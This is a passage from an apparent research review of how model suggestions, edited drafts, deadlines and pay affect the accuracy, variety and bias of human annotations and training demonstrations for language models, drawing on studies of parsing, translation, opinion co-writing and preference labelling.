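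*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) had already reported the same inflation in a task with much stricter rules. Five MIT students with months of training and practice analysed the grammar of 360 sentences by learners of English. They labelled each word with its part of speech, the word it depended on, and the relation between the two. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another corrected the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. The students did not know whether they were correcting the work of a person or a program. To prevent passive approval, they had to delete a mark beside each word to approve it.

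The table shows the share of words for which each parser found the right dependency and relation, according to each set of labels.

| Parser | Labels made by people | Labels corrected from its own output | Labels corrected from the other parser's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well on labels people had made from scratch, but each outscored the other on labels built from its own output. Each also scored slightly higher on labels built from the other's output than on those made from scratch, because the two parsers made some of the same mistakes. A developer who takes suggestions from one model and tests a different one may therefore still get an inflated score. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama's labels agreed with GPT-4's more than either model's labels agreed with people's.

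To test which labels were better, Berzak and colleagues also had the fifth student choose between the versions where they differed, without knowing their sources. The student preferred the labels people had made from scratch 57 to 64 per cent of the time. This figure rose to 74 to 85 per cent when only one of the parsers had proposed the rejected label, and was 52 to 58 per cent when both had. Some of the overall preference may reflect extra work, since two people had produced each from-scratch version and only one had corrected each parser's output. But the extra work would not explain why each parser did best on its own corrected output.

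None of these experiments used preference labels, but the formula from reward modelling can be used to estimate how a default could affect them. Suppose two answers are equally good and the form pre-selects the one that an existing reward model favours. If half the annotators keep the default and the rest split evenly between the two answers, the pre-selected answer wins 75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.1. If the existing reward model favours long answers, the form will tend to pre-select them, and a reward model trained on the resulting labels will learn to give extra credit for length.

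### Missed errors and needless corrections

People who review suggestions can undercorrect, by accepting a wrong suggestion, or overcorrect, by rejecting a right one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors among 2,784 people in the United States. Participants looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a statement giving the company's greenhouse gas emissions for a certain year "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

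The researchers randomly varied three features. Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

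People who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, and they undercorrected more and overcorrected less. According to the abstract, the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but the abstract omits that their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 (p = 0.028). A regression that also accounted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent found no difference in accuracy.

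This is surprising because 57 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, so rejecting every suggestion would have scored higher than accepting every one. If the typing requirement had made people equally reluctant to reject right and wrong suggestions, accuracy would have fallen. The requirement must therefore have reduced mainly unjustified rejections. Perhaps having to enter the right figure made people look for it, and some then found that the suggestion was right. The experiment did not test this explanation.

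Whether it is worth accepting more undercorrection to reduce overcorrection depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and a design raises undercorrection and lowers overcorrection by 5 percentage points each. Annotators would miss two or three more errors but make about 47 fewer needless changes. That is a good result if the aim is the most accurate dataset, but it may be a bad one if the aim is to find the model's faults, because later training would repeat the errors that people miss.

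Early errors and the bonus had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. As described, the procedure gave participants no feedback on their first three answers, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to become more suspicious. People may adjust more when they can see how good a tool is. *Pre-annotation Matters*, by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, compared three tools for labelling the grammar of an Alsatian dialect and found that annotators adapted their correction effort to the quality they perceived.

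Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey on attitudes to AI a week before the task, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Sceptics overcorrected more but were still more accurate overall. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain this result. The mix of suggestions also favoured sceptics. With a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, being ready to reject its answers would help much less and might lower accuracy.

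Participants spotted 82 per cent of misspelt numbers and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Since Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, we can't say how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused. Participants who didn't know the rules might have picked the same wrong figures unaided.

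### Why agreement cannot settle the question

Higher agreement among annotators who see suggested labels doesn't show that the labels are right, though projects often cite it to defend suggestions. In a typical case, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes two annotators who checked a language model's labels for sentiment and emotion, and agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50 per cent longer. They went back to showing the labels.

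A hypothetical yes-or-no task shows why. Each annotator working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to each other's or the model's. With suggestions, half the time each annotator accepts the model's answer without checking it.

| Model's true accuracy | Suggestions shown? | Annotators' accuracy | Agreement between two annotators | Model's accuracy measured against one annotator |
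|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| 70% | Yes | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| 90% | No | 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 90% | Yes | 85% | 79% | 87% |

Annotators agree with each model more often when they see its suggestions. The stronger model's suggestions make the labels better and the weaker model's make them worse, so a developer can't tell from agreement alone whether suggestions improved the labels.

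The last column also shows that suggestions can raise a score and make it more accurate. Unassisted labels contain people's own mistakes, which make both models look worse than they are. The assisted labels make the weaker model look far too good, but they come closer than the unassisted labels to the stronger model's true accuracy. GPT-4's rise from 0.47 to 0.79 therefore shows that the suggestions changed its score, but not which score was closer to its true accuracy.

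High agreement between people's labels and a model's does not prove that people copied the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of individual people and then with the majority label. It reports that majority voting raised agreement by an average of 0.08 on the alpha scale, where 1 is perfect, even though the individual labels stayed the same. Voting removes some of people's random errors, so the majority label from people who saw suggestions should be compared with the majority label from people who did not, as Schroeder and colleagues did.

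### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can measure accuracy directly when the right answers are known. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) did this for part-of-speech tagging, in which people mark each word as a noun, an adjective and so on. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand. Later they corrected automatic tags for the same sentences, half tagged by a good program and half by a weak one. Fort and Sagot compared the results with an existing expert-annotated collection.

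| Annotator | Program's accuracy | By hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both programs. With the good one, this annotator did better than either the program or the annotator working alone. This can happen if the program prevents slips and the person catches the program's obvious mistakes. The more accurate annotator gained nothing from the good program and did worse with the weak one, making errors so obvious that Fort and Sagot attribute them to a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions.

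The two annotators took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to tag ten sentences by hand, but both took 2.5 minutes with the best program's tags. The accuracy figures are less reliable, because each comes from one person and about 500 words, and the annotators had already seen the sentences once.

The first annotator's errors were also mostly scattered when tagging by hand, but errors made when starting from the good program's tags followed that program's tendency to mark past participles as adjectives. Consistent errors like these can do more harm in training than the same number of scattered ones.

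*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger and better-balanced experiment from a Czech grammar project. Four annotators each worked through the same 10,000 words, divided into eight sets. For each set, two people corrected a parser's output and two worked from scratch, and no one saw the same text twice. The people who set the project's guidelines then compared the four versions and resolved the differences to produce an answer key.

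Without any other aids, annotators chose the right dependency and relation for 95.0 per cent of words when they corrected the parser's output and 94.5 per cent when they worked from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. They agreed with each other more when they corrected the parser's output, and across all the conditions tested, working from scratch took about 1.7 times as long. An error that all four annotators made would not have been caught in the answer key. But if the two who corrected the parser's output had accepted a mistake and at least one of the other two had not made it, the guideline setters would have seen the difference.

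This result is hard to reconcile with Berzak and colleagues' finding that correcting a parser produced worse labels. The quality of the suggestions may partly explain the difference. The Czech parser had got about 91 per cent of dependencies and labels right in an earlier test on similar text, while the English parsers got about 82 per cent right on learners' sentences, which were unlike their training text. The studies also made different comparisons. Mikulová and colleagues compared one person using a parser to one person working without one, while Berzak and colleagues compared one person using a parser to two people.

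The largest reported improvement comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a study led by a different Beck. Students judged whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned the government's pandemic measures, or were unrelated to them. Students without suggestions matched the experts' labels 71 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for those who received suggestions from a fixed model.

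However, the 60 tweets in this test came from the same 200 that had trained the suggestion model. The model's suggestions were correct for 97 per cent of them, compared with 68 per cent of tweets held out of training. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than the group did. The test shows that people benefit from very good suggestions, but not that they can recognise bad ones.

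On new tweets, the students rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions. Some mistakes were easy to see, such as when the model labelled a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on government measures. But these tweets had no expert labels, so we don't know how many mistakes the students accepted. The researchers excluded one student, from a third group, who spent less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. Excluding that student makes sense for building a dataset, but it removes an example of the behaviour the experiment was meant to detect.

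### Experts

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) tested nine specialists in medicine and teaching, who marked the steps of reasoning in students' diagnoses, such as forming a hypothesis or weighing evidence. Five of them saw a model's suggestions in grey and had to click to accept each one. They were told to accept a suggestion only if they would have made the same annotation themselves.

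The specialists who saw suggestions accepted just over half of them. Their labels still agreed with the model's more than the labels of the four specialists without suggestions did, by about 0.1 on the alpha scale. Schulz and colleagues call this bias negligible because a specialist with suggestions and one without agreed about as well as two without. That comparison is better evidence than high agreement among people who all saw the same suggestions, but it doesn't measure accuracy. In the medical task, some of the extra agreement with the model remained after the suggestions stopped. If that effect is real, hiding the suggestions for a final check would not fully restore independent judgement.

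Pre-filling labels seems to be riskier for experts than offering them options. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 clinicians who marked procedures and other medical concepts in patients' notes and matched them to a standard list. The clinicians generally learned when to rely on the software, but when it filled in annotations beforehand, they accepted some they should have rejected and added fewer of their own. A second reviewer who checks only the existing annotations would not find those the first clinician left out.

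## Experiments on writing from a model's draft

An annotator who sees a suggested label either keeps it or changes it. A drafted answer contains many smaller suggestions about which facts to mention, in what order and in what tone, and the annotator accepts each one they don't change. If the edited answer is used as a training demonstration, a model learns to imitate all of it, including the parts the annotator didn't change.

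### How a model's text enters a demonstration

The simplest approach is to give people a model's draft and ask them to improve it. For *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of edited model answers, 25 experienced editors checked each answer's relevance and facts, then corrected its content and style. Their guidelines recommended changing 20 to 40 per cent of the text, so most of the model's wording stayed. This target could lead editors to make needless changes to a nearly perfect draft or stop too soon on a poor one.

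For *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators wrote comments on model answers, and a separate group edited the answers using the combined comments. An editor working from comments may overlook a fault that none of them mention.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators chose which of two responses they preferred, then improved it by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix. The improved version ranked above both originals in the preference data, and a developer could also use it as a demonstration. If the model made the revision, the edited response may contain no words written by a person.

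Autocomplete adds a model's text in smaller pieces, by proposing the next words as the annotator types. Annotators can also use a chatbot without permission, by pasting in the prompt and submitting the reply as their own. The dataset then lists the answer as human-written, with no record of the draft. A keystroke log would show that a long answer was pasted, but not that an annotator
 had retyped one from a chatbot. Lambert judges that people now write demonstrations mainly for problems that are still hard for models, which makes hidden chatbot use especially wasteful.

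Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to the words an editor kept and the words an editor wrote. The loss for a demonstration is the sum of −log p over its words, where p is the probability the model gave each word based on the words before it. A word given a probability of 90 per cent adds 0.11 to the loss, while one given 5 per cent adds 3.0. If the draft came from the model being trained, most of the kept words will already have a high probability, so the edits provide most of the training signal. If the draft came from a different model, training on the kept words also teaches the model that other model's habits.

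### Less variety

Drafts can make a collection of texts more alike even when each text is good. In an early experiment by Arnold and colleagues, summarised in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022), people who typed with suggestions wrote shorter and more predictable text. In work by Padmakumar and He, cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), how alike people's essays were depended on how varied their assistant's suggestions were.

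Translation provides the most detailed measurements, because translators often correct a machine's output instead of starting from scratch. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared the two methods on three existing collections of translated news and subtitles. He measured lexical variety by dividing the number of different words in a translation by its total number of words. The table shows how much lower this ratio was for edited and raw machine translations than for translations people wrote from scratch.

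| Translation | Machine output after editing | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, subtitles | −3.9% | −10.9% |
| English to French, subtitles | −1.2% | −6.0% |
| Chinese to English, news | −4.8% | −7.0% |

For the subtitles, editors closed about two-thirds of the gap in German and four-fifths in French. We can't make the same calculation for the Chinese news, because the raw output in the table came from a different system than the drafts.

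Professionals edited the subtitles, but the people who translated them from scratch may have been volunteers, so skill could explain some of the difference. Comparing edited drafts from different translation systems avoids this problem. Drafts from neural systems were better by one measure, since they needed fewer corrections than drafts from older statistical systems, but their vocabulary was less varied and remained so after editing (−4.2 per cent against −3.5 in German, and −1.9 against −0.7 in French).

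These losses are small, and a reader is unlikely to notice them in a single text. Toral cites an earlier study in which neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 linguistic features could tell edited translations from ones written from scratch. A reviewer who approves demonstrations one at a time could easily miss a change that is measurable across the whole dataset.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites a growing body of evidence that particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns are especially common in AI-assisted text. Editors may correct a draft's content more readily than its tone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts wrote significantly longer replies. In the examples, they made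 substantive edits but kept the drafts' pleasantries. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives a similar example, in which a physician left the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. But another physician in the same study cut a 103-word draft to 59 words.

Some editors are asked specifically to remove a model's habits. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers made 8,035 edits to model text and assigned each edit to one of seven categories of fault. They chose "Other" only ten times. Models' faults may be predictable enough to fit the listed categories, but choosing "Other" also required naming a new category, which discouraged writers from using it.

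Drafts can reduce the variety of ideas as well as words. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without help, found 14 and 21 topics, and combined them into a list of 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22, produced lists of 14 and 12, and settled on 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics instead of adding their own.

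Each group had two people, each reading an assigned interview, so the difference between 27 and 12 could partly reflect the people or the interviews. A longer list isn't necessarily better. When all four experts discussed their lists, they agreed on 20 topics.

### Inherited errors and omissions

GPT-4's list entirely omitted five of those 20 topics, including policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended. Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as rare, but one of them, civil society advocacy, had 16.4 per cent coverage in the first set of interviews. The topics were included because two experts had worked without the list. If all four had started from it, they would probably have missed some of these topics. An editor who starts from a drafted answer can likewise overlook what it leaves out.

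People catch many outright errors when they can check the work. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), 49 people devised plans without help and another 48 saw a plan from GPT-4. Three of the 48 accepted an incorrect plan, and two of them submitted it. This rate is low, but a reader can check a plan by following its steps. A false claim in a medical or legal answer may look the same as a true one, so the result probably doesn't apply to text that readers need outside knowledge to check.

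The editor's expertise also seems to matter. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translations edited by professional translators with those edited by experts in natural language processing. Drafts from the weakest of three systems lowered the quality of the translators' final versions but not the experts'. DeepL produced the highest-scoring raw translations, but after editing, human reviewers scored Systran's translations higher than DeepL's, with averages of 89.7 and 84.5. A developer who chooses a drafting model by the quality of its unedited answers may therefore not get the best edited answers.

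These studies measured correctness or coverage. None of them tested whether people also take on a draft's opinions.

### Inherited opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone, with an assistant that suggested text in favor of social media, or with one that suggested text against it. The assistants used GPT-3 with hidden instructions. When a writer paused, a suggestion appeared within about 1.5 seconds, and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

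Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. The researchers scored sentences as 1 if they said social media is good, −1 if they said it is bad, and 0 if they said both or neither. People writing without an assistant averaged about −0.1. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 towards the opinion in its suggestions. Because these shifts were in opposite directions, the opinions must have caused them, not simply the presence of an assistant.

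Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant. A quarter of participants accepted none of its suggestions.

People who finished in under 160 seconds moved further towards the assistant's opinion (0.38) than those who took four to six minutes (0.20). Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience explains only part of the effect. However, they did not assign people to write quickly or slowly, so the faster writers may have been fast because they accepted more suggested text.

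The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The survey came soon after the task, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted. If such a change lasts, a biased draft could influence even the next answer an annotator writes without one.

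Few writers noticed the bias. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Asking annotators whether a draft seemed slanted would therefore miss much of the bias.

An ordinary drafting model probably has a smaller effect. The researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided, and 86 per cent of the assistants' full-sentence suggestions supported the intended view. The experiment also used a subject on which many people have no firm opinion. It did not measure factual errors or whether the posts became more alike.

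*Reactive Writers* (2026), which also used an opinionated assistant, offers an explanation for how opinions carry over. It found that people stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and developing the ones on the screen. If that explanation is right, an annotator can reject a suggestion's wording and still write about the subject it raised.

### The case for drafts

A draft can make the final text more accurate, especially when people find the task hard or unfamiliar. In a translation study that Toral reviews, readers of a software manual rated edited machine translations as more accurate than translations written from scratch and equally clear. But they rated the from-scratch translations higher for style and preferred them overall, by 63 to 37 per cent. In another study he reviews, crowdworkers preferred edited translations of Wikipedia articles into Arabic, French and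 German. Whether editing is an improvement therefore depends partly on how much style matters.

The medical evidence is closer to a chatbot demonstration. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors who edited answers from models available in September 2024 improved them, while doctors who wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, newer models' unedited answers scored higher than the doctors' answers. The comparison understates doctors' medical ability because they don't normally write chatbot-style answers, but it is still relevant to demonstrations, which are answers of that kind.

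As drafts improve, the expert's job becomes finding the few remaining faults, and experts may add little if those faults are hard to see. Developers still need some text written without AI to judge how much experts add. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians compared them with models' answers.

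The evidence on whether drafts save time is mixed. In Choi and colleagues' study, the three experts with usable times assigned topics to paragraphs at an average of 225 words a minute with GPT-4's suggestions and 96 without, but one became only 18 per cent faster and another nearly four times as fast. The experts' labels also moved towards GPT-4's. The physicians in the study of 10,679 replies spent more time reading and no less time replying when they had drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings in trials of drafted replies, though many clinicians felt their workload was lighter.

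A developer can't easily predict from the quality of the drafts how much time they will save. *DivEMT* (2022), which compared translation into six languages, found that the amount of editing people did was only weakly related to the systems' automatic quality scores. If fixing a draft takes as long as writing a fresh answer, using drafts saves no time and still risks carrying the model's habits into the answers.

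### Training on the edited text

The strongest evidence that a drafting model's tendencies carry over to a model trained on the resulting data comes from a question-writing task. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages with or without a model's suggestions. They collected 2,000 questions in each of 20 versions of the task and trained a question-answering model on each set.

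In the versions below, workers earned a bonus for questions that another model answered wrongly. The suggestions came from a model trained either on ordinary questions or on questions people had written to fool an AI. Scores measure how closely the trained model's answers matched the correct ones, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Source of suggestions | Median time per question | Score on ordinary questions | Score on questions written to fool an AI |
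|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 85.0 | 34.2 |
| Model trained on ordinary questions | 61.1 seconds | 86.5 | 30.1 |
| Model trained on questions written to fool an AI | 54.2 seconds | 84.7 | 36.9 |

The trained models did best on the kind of question the suggestion model had learned from, even though workers in every version could change or ignore the suggestions. The advantage on difficult questions also appeared in a second test set but not in a third. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each training set was small.

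When workers were offered no bonus for fooling a model, suggestions cut the median time from 57 to 38 seconds and did not change the trained model much. Its score on ordinary questions stayed almost the same (85.5 against 85.7), while its score on the difficult questions in the table fell from 28.3 to 25.3.

These workers wrote questions, and the trained model learned to find the answers in a passage, not to imitate the workers' prose. The experiment therefore can't show whether a chatbot would pick up a draft's tone or opinions.

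In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate edited drafts of hospital summaries and, separately, to imitate summaries that clinicians wrote. Three small language models first drafted summaries from patients' notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's summary for the same hospital stay. The researchers used simulated edits because no public collection of real ones exists.

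Training on either the edited drafts or the clinicians' own summaries made the models' output more like clinicians' writing, but less faithful to the patients' notes. Clinicians often know things that the notes don't contain, such as the result of an unrecorded conversation. A model trained to reproduce such details from the notes alone learns to invent them. The researchers estimate that in a real product, more than 45 per cent of 30,000 edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support.

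They then undid the unsupported edits before training. The results for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, show the effect on two scores that run from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Half of the unsupported edits undone | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| All identified unsupported edits undone | 0.37 | 0.58 |

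Undoing these edits restored nearly all the lost accuracy and kept most of the gain in overlap. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on all the edits. With these edits undone, they found the trained model's summary as good as the original model's or better in nine.

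The experiment shows that human corrections can introduce a fault the draft didn't have, and that answers written from scratch can have the same fault. It can't show what tired or trusting editors would leave in, because GPT-5.5 could copy from the clinician's finished summary, whereas a real editor has only the draft, the source material and their own knowledge. Simulated edits like these leave out most of the anchoring and satisficing that make drafts risky.

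Neither study compared chatbots trained on drafts that people had edited with chatbots trained on answers that people wrote from scratch, so the risk to chatbot demonstrations remains an inference. The inference is fairly strong for wording, because edited texts measurably keep some of the draft's habits and the training loss rewards a model for reproducing every word. It is weaker for opinions, because Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic with assistants built to be biased. A demonstration set covers thousands of topics, and the drafts may lean different ways or not at all.

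## Studies of time pressure, speed and fatigue

At least four things can affect how long an annotator spends on a label. They have different causes, so researchers have to test them in different ways.

| Influence | Example | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The task goes to someone else after ten minutes | Randomly assign different limits |
| Pay per item | A comparison pays the same however long it takes | Randomly assign pay per item or per hour |
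| The annotator's own pace | One person reads twice as fast as another | Record it, since researchers can't assign it |
| Fatigue | Attention drops after three hours | Show the same items early to some people and late to others |

A correlation between time and accuracy doesn't show how a deadline would affect accuracy. Suppose people take 20 seconds on easy items and get 95 per cent right, and take 60 seconds on hard items and get 70 per cent right. Slower answers are less accurate, yet a 30-second limit would probably lower accuracy by cutting short the work on hard items. Suppose instead that careful people take 60 seconds and careless people take 20. Slower answers are then more accurate, but a longer limit won't help the careless people if they don't use the extra time.

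Adjusting for time spent can also mislead, because the interface may change how long people take. Beck and colleagues made this adjustment in their regression on the emissions task. If having to type corrections made people look longer, and looking longer made them more accurate, the adjustment would have hidden part of the requirement's effect on accuracy.

### Experiments that vary the time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether extra time helps people reject a wrong suggestion. They asked 47 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The workers first practised on 15 students, learning the right answer each time, and the researchers told them the AI was 85 per cent accurate. The workers then judged 36 students in four blocks, which allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25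 seconds per student and came in random order. For eight of the students, the researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction.

People rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds. They rejected about 10 per cent of the other predictions whatever the limit, so extra time didn't make them disagree more in general. The size of the effect is uncertain because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each limit. The fitted increase between 10 and 25 seconds was 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 27.

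Rastogi and colleagues conclude that more time reduces anchoring. But everyone in this experiment saw a prediction, and people who saw none might also have made more mistakes in 10 seconds than in 25. The workers also couldn't move on until the time ran out, so a longer limit might not help annotators who can move on early and earn more by doing so.

More time may not improve every label, either. If the AI is right with probability c in a yes-or-no task, the accuracy of the final labels is:

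accuracy = c × P(accept a right suggestion) + (1 − c) × P(reject a wrong suggestion)

Suppose that, with extra time, people reject 67 per cent of an AI's wrong suggestions instead of 48 per cent, but accept 90 per cent of its right ones instead of 95 per cent. Their accuracy rises from 76 to 81 per cent if the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, but falls from 90 to 88 per cent if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time.

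Rastogi and colleagues propose giving people the shortest acceptable time when the AI is confident, and using the time saved for predictions it is unsure about. They prove that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time if extra time never lowers accuracy on the unsure predictions and never raises it on the confident ones. An overconfident AI could break the second condition, because people would then need time to catch its confident mistakes.

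They tested the proposal on 479 people, randomly assigned to five groups. This time the AI lacked three of the ten facts that people could see, so people sometimes had good reason to overrule it.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
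| AI, proposed allocation | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The proposed time allocation didn't improve overall accuracy, and it barely helped when the AI was unsure and wrong. People working without the AI for the same 25 seconds did far better on those students. Seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and the extra time recovered about one. Telling people that the AI was unsure recovered more, but no group saw the AI's confidence without the special time limits, so we can't tell whether the limits contributed anything.

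As a side effect, the allocation also lowered people's agreement with the AI's confident predictions to 84 per cent, compared with about 88 per cent in the groups given equal or random amounts of time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people came to distrust the AI because they spent the most time on its least confident predictions.

In a writing experiment, extra time also did little for people with early access to AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents and write an essay defending a decision. They randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

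People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began without it when the limit was 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones and remembered less of the documents. The longer limit greatly improved the essays of people who began without the chatbot but hardly changed the others'. If the same holds for experts who write demonstrations, giving them plenty of time won't undo the influence of a draft they see at the start. The groups assessed their own thinking almost the same way, so asking annotators how well they had thought might not reveal the problem.

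A deadline may also change how annotators interpret their instructions. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule, either under time pressure or after a forced delay. Based on that experiment, it predicts that people will rely more on a rule's purpose when hurried and more on its wording when delayed. If annotators applying a content policy behave this way, a deadline would systematically shift their labels toward the policy's purpose. However, people in the delayed group also had to write a short justification, which could have drawn their attention to the wording.

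None of these experiments involved preference labels, and no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned deadlines to people comparing chatbot answers. The likely damage depends on what hurried annotators do instead of judging carefully. Suppose a deadline leaves them no time to judge a fifth of comparisons. If they guess, the effect is the same as reversing a tenth of the labels at random, and collecting more labels can make up for it. If they pick the longer response, longer responses win 60 per cent of comparisons between equally good answers, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this bias.

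### What timing records show

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides unusually detailed timing records for preference labels. Seven students each compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, answering six questions about each pair. The students' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair.

The two stories in a pair averaged about 1,070 words together. Reading them in 108 seconds takes a speed of nearly 600 words a minute, more than twice what most adults manage, and leaves no time for the questions. The researchers kept the fastest student's labels, noting that this student was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. Removing those labels also changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question. Removing any one student changed them by at most 4.1 points. (An earlier version of the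 paper gives 2 to 4 points for the fastest student.)

Removing one student at a time would not reveal a careless annotator. Across all seven students, the models trained to reason at length won 55.2 per cent of the votes for the better story overall. If one student had flipped a coin for every pair, removing that student would have changed this figure by only about 0.9 percentage points. The largest change came from removing a student who favoured the reasoning models 80 per cent of the time, so the check mainly detects unusual preferences.

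Consistency between answers is somewhat better evidence of care. For six of the seven students, the choice of the better story overall matched their answer to at least one other question much more often than expected by chance. But someone who chose a favourite after one paragraph and selected it six times would also look consistent. Agreement between students was barely above chance, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences in taste. Having students judge some pairs twice would have helped separate taste from inattention.

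Timing records can also make one type of label look quicker to collect than another. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) found that people took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. It estimates that five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours, while five comparisons per painting would take 15 hours.

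These averages come from only five people, and each rating required two answers, one for how beautiful a painting was and one for how much the person liked it. Ratings therefore took 13.6 seconds per answer, so if a comparison required only one answer, the difference per answer is much smaller. People's comparisons also agreed less with one another than their ratings did, which offsets some of the time saved. With chatbot responses, comparisons could be slower than ratings, because an annotator has to read two responses instead of one.

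### Timers and pay in raters' work

*digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes working for an AI training platform from late 2025. Tasks had timers, and the software reassigned a task if the worker ran over. The platform calculated a productivity score from mouse movement, and a score below 65 per cent could limit a worker's access to tasks. Salomons started moving the mouse while reading and stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos. This is one person's account, but it shows how a productivity score could influence both who labels long texts and how carefully they read them.

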